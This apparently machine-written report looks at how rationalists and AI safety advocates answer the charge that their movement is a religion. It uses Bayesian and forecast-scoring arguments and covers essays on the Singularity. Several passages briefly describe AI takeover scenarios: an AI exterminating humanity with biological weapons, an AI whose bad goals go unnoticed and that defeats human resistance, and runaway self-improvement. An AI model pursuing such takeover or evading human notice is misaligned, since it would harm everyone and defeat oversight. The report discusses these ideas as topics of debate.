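# How rationalists and AI safety advocates have answered the charge that their movement is a religion

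## The charge of religion and the people who answer it

The rationalist community is a network of writers, programmers, researchers and donors who want to reason better than people usually do. Many of them think that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The community took shape in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. The AI safety community, the researchers, funders and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk from AI, grew partly out of it. Outsiders have compared both to a religion or a cult for most of that time. On its wiki page about criticisms, LessWrong acknowledges that people have called the site a cult "on numerous occasions". The page also gives the members' joke spelling, "phyg", which is "cult" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.

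Members have answered the charge since at least 2007. They have argued against it, written warnings to one another, scored their predictions, made bets, paid people to criticise them and, in some cases, agreed with the critics. In this report, a safeguard is any such argument, norm or practice meant to stop the group from holding its beliefs the way a faith does.

### From a mailing list to Lighthaven

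Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that people should help make it happen, as Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports. He later concluded that a superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity unless its builders took extraordinary care. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, turned to preventing that outcome.

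The blog Overcoming Bias started in 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for a long stretch, and his essays, the Sequences, became the community's most widely shared text. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish too. Some of its first users came from SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. He also wrote a 660,000-word novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which drew in hundreds more people.

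Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and argument, grew up alongside the rationalist movement. Toby Ord, William MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account of how the movement went from global poverty to AI. Yudkowsky and the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn helped steer it towards their own worry about AI. The two movements have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies, laboratories and think tanks, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel. The community's physical centre today is Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that the company behind LessWrong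 runs as a conference campus.

Many people who work on AI safety are not rationalists, and some of the most worried experts were never part of the rationalist community. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger and has put his own impression of the existential threat above 50%. The LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis remarks in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* that Hinton did not get that figure from a Harry Potter novel. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly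 permanent loss of power. Rationalists had been spreading the argument for fifteen years by then, so the survey does not prove that these researchers reached the worry independently, but it does make the worry hard to explain by membership in the rationalist community.

Metz found that several industry leaders influenced by rationalist ideas avoid the label, often because it invites ridicule. So when a researcher says "I am not a rationalist," an outsider can't tell from that alone whether it is true or the researcher is trying to avoid embarrassment.

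### Three charges under one word

"It's a religion" can mean that the movement's beliefs resemble apocalyptic prophecy, that the group behaves like a cult, or that its members are meeting religious needs. Critics often don't distinguish between these claims, and a good answer to one may be useless against another.

Scholars have compared predictions about AI with religious apocalypse. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, published "Apocalyptic AI", an article about the paradise that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected from robots. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who expect destruction, whose story it describes as the arrival of a quasi-magical entity that outwits everyone and ends the world. It sets this story beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them Jewish, Christian or Muslim.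 The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former transhumanist and now a fierce critic, likens the Singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the last judgment, and freezing the dead to resurrection.

That long list of failures is a fair reason to start out sceptical of anyone who predicts the end of the world. It does not settle the argument, because none of the failed prophets was describing a machine whose abilities other people could measure. Those who reject the comparison have to give reasons to think such AI is possible and dangerous, and their critics have to explain what is wrong with those reasons.

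The cult charge concerns conduct, including who controls members' money, housing, work and sex lives, what happens to people who leave, and whether anyone can contradict the leaders. Arguments about machine intelligence can't answer it. Asterisk, a magazine close to the community, concedes that rationalists have a tendency to spawn "high demand groups", a neutral term for groups that control much of their members' lives. The most notorious is the Zizians, a violent splinter group. How a group treats its members doesn't determine whether it is right about AI. At least one industry insider seems to think that Yudkowsky's circle mistreats its members but is right about AI. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" accused the circle of being deep in a "sex cult", then called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and said he takes him quite seriously.

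The charge about motives is the most personal of the three. In a May 2026 article excerpted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a San Francisco house for AI programmers, told Metz about a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. Torres admits having found, after leaving evangelical Christianity, that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology world. But Epstein is a humanist chaplain at Harvard who does for atheists roughly what a minister does for a congregation, so he can hardly mean that every religion-like thing is bad.

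Needing a belief does not make it false, but it does make the believer's word weaker evidence, since someone who needs a belief would probably hold it whether or not the evidence supported it. Denying the need is therefore a poor reply, and often a false one. A better reply would show that believers revise their views when the evidence changes, including in directions they dislike.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

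Metz's August 2025 article contained all three versions of the charge. He called Lighthaven a temple, described the concerns about AI as "near-religious" and likened a weekly reading group on the Sequences to Bible study. He quoted Epstein, who asked how much more "cult-y" a group with so much money and influence would have to be before it counted as a cult, and answered, "Not much." Epstein added that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of a fantastical future.

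Eight days later Davis interviewed Metz on the record. Davis objected most to the audio commentary, in which Metz had called the expectation of human-level AI "an argument based on faith". Rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, Davis said, and METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that nobody knows how to build such a machine and that trend lines sometimes slow or stop. That is a reasonable objection to a forecast. It is also an objection to an argument, which was Davis's point: one can think an uncertain inference weak without calling it faith. (The trend has not stopped. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.)

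Some of the dispute was about what "near-religious" meant. One reader of the interview noted that rationalists, who tend to think poorly of religion, take it to mean "held without evidence", while a newspaper's wider readership may take it to mean only that a concern is morally demanding and shared by a close community.

By May 2026, critics had linked the charge to a criminal case. In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's gate. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, blamed "an apocalypse cult". Religion News Service used the episode to introduce TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 for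 seven overlapping ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and includes Andreessen's camp in it. Epstein compared the two sides to sects.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, finds the TESCREAL grouping dishonest. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Brennan still admits that the groups are related: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the term highly polemical and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. A category that includes both people who want AI stopped and people who want it unregulated cannot explain much about why either group believes what it does, though the acronym may well describe their common origins.

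On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. His farewell note said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and added that the company has no plan yet. The note drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Politicians took sides, and on 16 September an account linked to the US Department of War announced that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a student newspaper's essay on these ideologies, opens with that post.

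The essays that followed were harsher than Metz's article. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the community of incubating salvation stories and abusive psychological experiments, and treats its winter ceremony, Secular Solstice, as a religious feast. He rejects the idea of a conspiracy, though, and describes "a social scene" whose friendships, funding and love affairs run through the institutions that now ask for public trust. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese version of the essay, lists his remedies as compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight, none of which depends on calling the movement a religion. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls the rationalists an eschatological movement awaiting a "Machine God". Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, makes the bluntest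 accusation, that everyone else in AI safety is in effect "a smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky. On that theory, a safety researcher with no ties to Berkeley counts as part of the smokescreen, so it is hard to see what evidence Gyges would accept against it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker belongs to the same wave, but his exchange with Alexander is mostly about whether the forecasts are any good, and the apocalypse charge has to be settled on that question. Both men lose their tempers a little. Alexander had complained that Pinker promoted claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls himself and Alexander "both rationalists", calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, and insists that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. In November Pinker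 (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticized AI 2027, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which one ending has an AI exterminate humanity with biological weapons. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, had already replied with a list of occasions since 2019 on which, he says, Pinker doubted that AI would get much better shortly before it did.

### How much a safeguard proves

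Rationalists often reply to the other two charges by pointing at their own habits: a cult would not pay people to criticise it, and a faith would not keep score of its predictions. Whether that works depends on a comparison. A safeguard is evidence that a group tracks the truth only in so far as groups that track the truth are more likely to have it than groups that deceive themselves. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

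odds after = odds before × P(safeguard | the group tracks the truth) / P(safeguard | the group deceives itself)

Here the odds are the probability that the group tracks the truth divided by the probability that it deceives itself. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If this ratio is close to 1, the safeguard barely changes an observer's odds, however admirable it looks.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 80% of truth-tracking groups would hold a contest for the best criticism of their views, and that 60% of self-deceiving groups would too, because a contest is good publicity and the hosts pick the judges. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. An observer who began at even odds that a group was truth-tracking would move to odds of 4 to 3 after seeing it hold a contest, raising the probability by seven percentage points to about 57%. A refusal to hold one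 would be stronger evidence, because the ratio would be 0.2/0.4 and the probability would fall to 33%.

Having several safeguards is weaker evidence that a group tracks the truth than one might expect. Five safeguards, each with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, would raise the probability from 50% to about 81%, but only if they were independent given the kind of group it is. They rarely are, because a community that prides itself on looking open-minded will tend to adopt all five for the same reason, so the later ones add very little. A single practice that self-deceiving groups seldom manage is stronger evidence than all five. If half of truth-tracking groups had it and only one in twenty of the others did, it would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. Such practices tend to have results the group cannot choose, such as a lost bet, a bad score from an outside judge, or a public change of mind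 that left somebody worse off.

Coxon gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested. His sacrifice is strong evidence against the theory that such warnings are marketing, but much weaker evidence against self-deception, because people who sincerely expected the end of the world have given away their property before.

The critics' evidence has to pass the same test. Metz likened the Tuesday reading group to a Bible study, while a longtime member told him that people compare Lighthaven to a college campus or the MIT Media Lab. Healthy and unhealthy communities alike have reading groups, shared houses and annual songs, so these are only weak evidence that a community is unhealthy. Proof that members could not leave, or that they lost their jobs for disagreeing, would be much stronger. Even if the movement probably tracks the truth, it does not follow that AI will probably kill everyone,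 because careful people with honest methods are sometimes wrong.

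## Can a forecast be dismissed because it sounds absurd?

The religion charge often persuades people without any argument about AI. A machine that outwits everybody and ends the world sounds like something from the Book of Revelation, and most people feel entitled to reject such a claim on hearing it. Yudkowsky answered that feeling in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, a short 2007 essay on Overcoming Bias about forecasts of technology rather than religion. It seemed to him that people objected to those forecasts unusually strongly, and he suspected that people are most alert to absurdity when it may be a sign of cheating.

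The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike what one is used to. Yudkowsky describes it as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something probable because it resembles a typical case. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) retells the best-known experiment on representativeness, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear protests, and asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability. Because the description resembled a feminist, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above plain "bank teller", though the first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yudkowsky's examples of what triggers the absurdity heuristic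 are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and "machines thinking".

Dismissing claims that sound absurd usually works. Most things fall when dropped, and most people who promise otherwise are mistaken or trying to sell something. Yudkowsky wanted to know when we can predict the exceptions.

A known physical law is sometimes a better guide than appearances. Anyone who understands why objects fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation, though people may not quite believe it until they see the balloon go up. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that a human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years, which engineers achieved in 1915.

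Evidence can outweigh appearances even when nobody knows the underlying law. Yudkowsky's example is a set of studies which, he says, show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect. People reject this result because it seems obvious to them that medicine cures. Health economists still argue about the result, so the example is an awkward one. He adds that appearances are no guide over long periods, because the surface rules of the world change too much in fifty years. One reader complained that this skipped the interesting question of which features of the world are stable and for how long.

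Yudkowsky does set a limit, noting that none of the twentieth century's absurdities, as far as anyone knows, violated the law of conservation of energy, which physicists had by 1850. Another reader replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as energy. Even so, the exception was small, and an exact equation described it.

### Scoring the dismissals

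Yudkowsky ends the essay with the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, which means assigning equal probability to every possible answer (50% each for a yes-or-no question). He writes that someone using the heuristic "would have been better off saying 'I don't know'."

Testing this requires a way to score forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2 and the sign reversed, it becomes a loss in bits, and a smaller loss is better:

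loss = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Someone who always answers 50% loses exactly 1 bit per question. Someone who gives a claim 1% loses 0.014 bits if it turns out false and 6.64 bits if it turns out true, so one bad dismissal wipes out the gains from nearly six good ones. If a fraction *f* of the claims come true, saying 1% beats saying 50% as long as

6.64*f* + 0.014(1 − *f*) < 1

which works out at *f* below about 15%. For someone who says 0.1%, a bad dismissal costs 9.97 bits and the threshold drops to about 10%. The table gives the bits lost on 100 claims.

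| Probability given to every claim | 5 come true | 10 come true | 15 come true | 40 come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 31 | 47 | 63 | 142 |
| 1% | 35 | 68 | 101 | 267 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 150 | 399 |

A reader who defended Yudkowsky imagined someone who calls predictions absurd, means that they have a 1% chance of coming true, and is right nine times in ten. Over a hundred predictions, that person's overconfidence would lead to a loss of 68 bits, compared with 47 for a forecaster who said 10%, but answering "I don't know" every time would lose 100. For Yudkowsky's claim to hold, absurd-sounding predictions must have come true more than one time in seven if people gave them a 1% chance, or more than one in ten if people dismissed them more firmly.

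He gave no count. The sharpest objection in the comments was that he had looked back only at the absurdities that happened, "a highly self-selected sample", and ignored the absurd predictions that were forgotten because they never came true. Another reader quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright Brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

The objector later drew a useful distinction between two meanings of "absurd." It can mean that a claim looks implausible on the surface, which is surely some evidence against it, or that its probability is below one in a hundred, or one in a thousand. Looking strange can't by itself justify a number that low for an event decades away. A critic can reasonably consider AI doom unlikely because it sounds weird, but needs another argument to put its probability at 0.1%.

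### The record of old predictions

In 2022 two people tried to count how often earlier futurists had been right. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics asked how well earlier futurists had done. He commissioned a small research firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were chosen because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their predictions had come true. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to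 go on).

Only the predictions rated 4 or 5 have much to do with absurdity. Among those made at least thirty years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17, for a total of 25 of 62, or 40%. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who gave each prediction a 1% chance would have lost about 167 bits, compared with 62 for someone who gave each a 50% chance. If the 12 ambiguous cases count as failures, the success rate is still 34%.

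This supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the ratings measured how difficult a prediction was, not how absurd it sounded. A rating of 4 meant only that a prediction ran above trend or was unusually detailed. One of Asimov's correct predictions, made in 1964, was that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and it's hard to imagine anyone laughing at that.

The software engineer Dan Luu got much lower figures from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He could not score several of them because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. Among the rest, Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, all below the 15% threshold. Four of Kurzweil's 59 predictions came true, so a person who gave each one a 1% chance would have lost about 27 bits, compared with 59 bits for a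 person who gave each one 50%. Kurzweil's correct predictions also tended to be dull, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse, while his prediction that robotic legs would have paraplegics walking by the early 2000s was wrong.

Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky were far too generous. Arb graded a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport as "unambiguously right", though Luu does not count them as a prediction, and Karnofsky's percentages left out near misses. Luu writes that Karnofsky's errors and rounding lean heavily towards the conclusion Karnofsky favours. In a small check, described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore some of Asimov's predictions. The model gave the same grade as Arb on 7 of 10 and was generally harsher. So 40% is probably too high, though half that figure would still be above 15%.

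The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on who is predicting. The forecasters whom Luu rated highly knew their subjects in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer, got about half of his nine 2004 predictions about software right, and internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s predicted the importance of the web browser with what Luu calls uncanny accuracy. Luu picked these people from memory and admits that this may bias the comparison. Experts were also sometimes wrong when they were dismissive. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, for example, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share.

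Yudkowsky's sweeping version is therefore wrong, or at least unproven. A stranger's bold vision of the future deserves a low probability, and people who have assigned low probabilities to such visions have mostly scored well. A bold claim from someone who understands the underlying mechanism deserves much more than 1%. Yudkowsky himself was skeptical of futurists in general, and wrote on the SL4 mailing list in 2006 that popular futurism was "screwed up" far beyond his power to repair it.

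### Alexander and the very long skyscraper

Fifteen years after the essay, Scott Alexander himself used absurdity as his main argument in a post making fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. After a reader expressed concern, Alexander asked in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* why this was fair, given that he believed in things, including AI risk, that many people find self-evidently silly.

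His defence is that every argument eventually relies on an appeal to absurdity. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. That assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could research Saudi construction costs, but he would still be assuming that there is no secret Saudi programme to develop miraculous building methods, and his only argument against that is that it's ridiculous. People have to question some assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them. When writing for others, he suggests, one can stop at the first point where the readers agree. As a young man he read a book of bad studies claiming to prove extrasensory perception, went looking for rebuttals, and found sceptics who only jeered. They failed him because they were pretending to settle a live dispute while offering only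 ridicule.

That rule is no help to a person thinking alone, and Alexander doesn't think Yudkowsky's three cases are much help either. They cover the rare occasions when somebody hands over the contrary facts "on a silver platter", but they don't help a person decide when to look for such facts.

Alexander instead offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. The most useful part is calibration training, in which people compare the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened. A person who finds that events they gave 1% happen a third of the time is ending their inquiries too soon. Under the logarithmic score, their penalty would be more than twice that of someone who always said 50%. Alexander also recommends listening when a trusted person asks for a second look, and occasionally checking something that seems certain, in the hope that if everyone does this, someone will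 catch the ideas that only seem absurd.

Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim has come to one's attention. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058. Neom deserves a moment's thought only because the Saudi government proposed to spend $500 billion on it. A doubter therefore has to explain why the government would waste the money, and Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. He concedes that this is nearly the same as Bulverism, which he hates. Bulverism means explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is wrong.

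Critics who trace AI fears to an unmet need for religion are doing what Alexander did to the Saudis. A good explanation of why so many clever people believe something strange removes one reason to take the belief seriously. But the explanation has to cover all of those people, and a religious need accounts for the worried academics in Grace's survey less well than it might for a reading group in Berkeley.

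### Machines thinking

One of the four items on Yudkowsky's 2007 list no longer belongs there. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years, explained in his blog post "The Singularity Is Far" why he thought the singularity was a long way off. He joked that if it ever came, he expected "frequent outages and terrible customer service". In October 2026, in his post "The Mathocalypse", Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in his field, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in practice. He also reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof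 introduces a completely new construction.

The proof does not refute Aaronson's 2008 post, since a machine can prove hard theorems without setting off a Singularity. To his credit, he also told his readers that people have a duty to give reasons that can be refuted. But anyone who thought it absurd that a machine could do original mathematics was shown to be wrong within twenty years.

Citing only that success would repeat the mistake Yudkowsky's readers caught. The dates Yudkowsky gave early on for superhuman AI and for a nanotechnology disaster passed without either happening. Kurzweil, whose view of the Singularity is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, wrote in 2001 that within ten years science would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Pessimists outside the community also made forecasts that failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions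 would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

The logarithmic score also penalizes confident believers when they are wrong. *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is a famous work of professional futurism. Karnofsky cites a study that judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate, while his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener lost about two bits per forecast, twice what they would have lost by giving each forecast a 50% chance.

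### A reply that any prophet can use

Rationalists are right that a forecast's strangeness is a poor reason to think it almost certainly false. But they sometimes overestimate how much this helps their case, since removing a reason to disbelieve a claim doesn't add evidence for it. The magazine GOOD once defended discussion of the Singularity by pointing out that millions of Americans reject evolution because it sounds absurd. But biologists accept evolution because of evidence from fossils and genes, and the Singularity needs comparable evidence of its own.

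Even if the future will be strange in general, that doesn't make any particular strange forecast likely. If a hundred absurd forecasts are independent and each has a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, but it is still right to bet against each of them. A doomsday group can truthfully tell its recruits that the future will astonish them and that scoffers have been wrong before. Because this argument is as useful to deluded groups as to careful ones, hearing it from rationalists should hardly change an observer's estimate of which kind they are. The argument may also do some harm, because people who learn to distrust their sense of the absurd lose one of their defences against nonsense. Alexander's version is safer in this respect, since he keeps using that sense and checks how often it raises a false alarm.

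The best defence is that Yudkowsky never gave a general licence to believe absurd things. The balloon-seller has a calculation, while a prophet has only a date and a vision, so the apparent absurdity of the prophecy should still count against it. But something that merely looks like a calculation isn't enough. Kurzweil plotted curves to support his "law of accelerating returns", but Luu points out that he looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Semiconductor engineers already expected the performance gains to slow, and universities were teaching this to undergraduates. A mechanism counts when people who know the field recognise it and it yields predictions that could prove wrong.

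By that standard, the forecast that AI would become extremely capable has done well. Luu recalls that by 2012 several people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. They had seen the data and understood the technique.

The forecast that such AI will kill everyone has weaker support. Many specialists take the arguments for it seriously, but nobody can calculate the chance of extinction the way one calculates the lift of a balloon. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, still considers the risk important. But he wants more allowance for the uncertainty that builds up in chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts, and he thinks that "something is going wrong when people see it as all but assured".

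Both sides of that disagreement can draw on Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter. It says people overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, though seven steps at 90% each have only a 48% chance of all occurring. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, which is 52% for seven independent dangers at 10% each. He put human extinction this century in the second group, since many different things could cause it. Extinction by AI looks more like the first group if it requires that somebody builds a dangerous system, that its goals are bad, that nobody notices in time and that it defeats human resistance, and more like the second if there are many ways to lose control and any of them would be enough.

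Vivid stories make the likelihood of a chain of events harder to judge. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the United States would then collapse. A separate group estimated the probability of the collapse alone, and gave a lower figure. A reader who has spent months with detailed scenarios of AI takeover may stop finding the idea absurd, even without new evidence.

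## Essays on whether the Singularity or rationalism is a religion

Even a correct forecast can be a religion's creed, so defending strange forecasts does not answer critics who mean "religion" literally. Rationalists and transhumanists have replied to these critics directly since about 2010. Some say that the word fits everything, some that the Singularity differs from the Rapture in the respects that matter, and some that the answer makes no difference.

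### Gurus, scriptures and buses

Scott Alexander wrote *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015) after the programmer Eric Raymond called environmentalism a religion. Raymond had listed its sins (driving gas-guzzlers), its taboos (genetically modified food), its apocalypse and its weekly ritual of recycling. Alexander had seen people say the same of transhumanism, social justice, liberalism, conservatism, capitalism, Apple and Unix, so he tried describing the least religious things he could think of in religious terms. He described doctors as white-robed priests who consult a holy book and promise long life to the obedient. He also described not stepping in front of buses as a religion with a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways), holy places (crosswalks) and terrible vengeance on sinners.

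Critics can make a movement sound like a religion by renaming ordinary things: well-known figures become gurus, books become scriptures, and any worry about the future becomes an eschatology, a doctrine of the last days. A critic who has already decided that the evidence is against a movement will add that its members believe on faith. In the comments, one reader thought social justice resembled Protestantism because it gives no credit for doing more than one's duty. Alexander answered that every moral philosophy either gives such credit or doesn't, so critics could call any of them Catholic or Protestant accordingly.

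A feature that rationalism shares with road safety is almost no evidence that rationalism is a religion. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so a long list of such features is no better evidence than a short one.

Alexander saw that this argument "goes just a little too far". If Communists started sacrificing animals to statues of Mao, something deeper would be going on than having a famous leader. He felt that environmentalism was more religious than gun control, though both are political causes. A person can build a life philosophy, a taste in art and a circle of friends around the environment, but hardly anyone does that with gun control. He decided that these are the marks of a culture. Yudkowsky had written that every cause wants to be a cult, and Alexander preferred to say that every cause wants to be a community. He objected to the word "religion" because it also suggests blind faith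 and magical thinking. He calls this the Worst Argument in the World, which means putting a thing in a category so that people will react to it as they do to the category's typical members.

By Alexander's own measures, though, rationalism is much closer to environmentalism than to gun control. Many members in Berkeley find their friends, housemates, jobs and winter holiday inside the community. Alexander also concedes that members of any "belief-based community", his suggested replacement for "religion", will take evidence against its core beliefs as an attack on who they are, much as religious fanatics do. A sensible critic could accept the new term and still make the same accusation.

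### The Rapture and the intelligence explosion

Followers of the preacher Harold Camping expected an earthquake to announce Judgment Day on May 21, 2011. The day before, a blogger complained in First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) that people were joking about Camping while Time and The New York Times covered the Singularity very respectfully. Anyone who defends that coverage needs to explain how the Singularity differs from Camping's prediction.

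The most obvious difference between the Singularity and a religion is that the Singularity involves no gods. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous Singularity Utopia (2011) contrasted faith in supernatural powers with confidence in human skill, and said that critics who equate a technological utopia with paradise might as well conclude that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. That is a fair point about logic, but a person can still hold a belief as a zealot would after removing God from it. In the same article, Singularity Utopia looked forward to eternal life, free travel to any planet and free products made at home, called the Singularity an ideology based "wholly on logic and rationality", and attributed the critics' doubts to intellectual poverty.

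*The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, a short LessWrong post that collected articles on both sides, received a reply about a Facebook group named Singularity 2045. The group asked members to send "Singularity messages" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of each month. One reader thought some believers were behaving in a very religious way, while another attributed the group to a single enthusiast.

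A different reader offered a better line: if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one with "a plausible mechanism of action". *Future of AI 5* (2016), a post on a machine-learning researcher's blog, describes the mechanism, though its author is making fun of it. People build intelligent machines that can build intelligent machines, and the cascade runs away. Unlike the Rapture, the cascade depends on quantities that somebody could in principle measure. Say that the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor and that each later generation needs half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations fit into four years:

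total time = first step / (1 − ratio) = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 years

If each generation instead needs 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements go first, the tenth step alone takes about ten years and there is no intelligence explosion. Believers and doubters can argue about which ratio is right, and either side could turn out to be wrong. The mechanism covers only the growth of intelligence, so predicting immortality or extinction requires further argument.

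Pessimism about AI does not by itself distinguish the movement from a religion. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader observed that most people there who took the Singularity seriously expected it to be very bad for humanity, which is an odd thing to believe for comfort. But *Future of AI 5* points out that many religions also allow for two outcomes on the day of judgment, and it describes the AI debate as being about reaching heaven rather than hell. The difference seems to be in who gets saved. In most stories of judgment, believers do better than scoffers, whereas an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned about it. Even freezing the dead, which some members pay for, would work just as well for someone who thought the talk of AI was nonsense. Believers may still get something in this life, such as the feeling of belonging to the few who understand what is coming.

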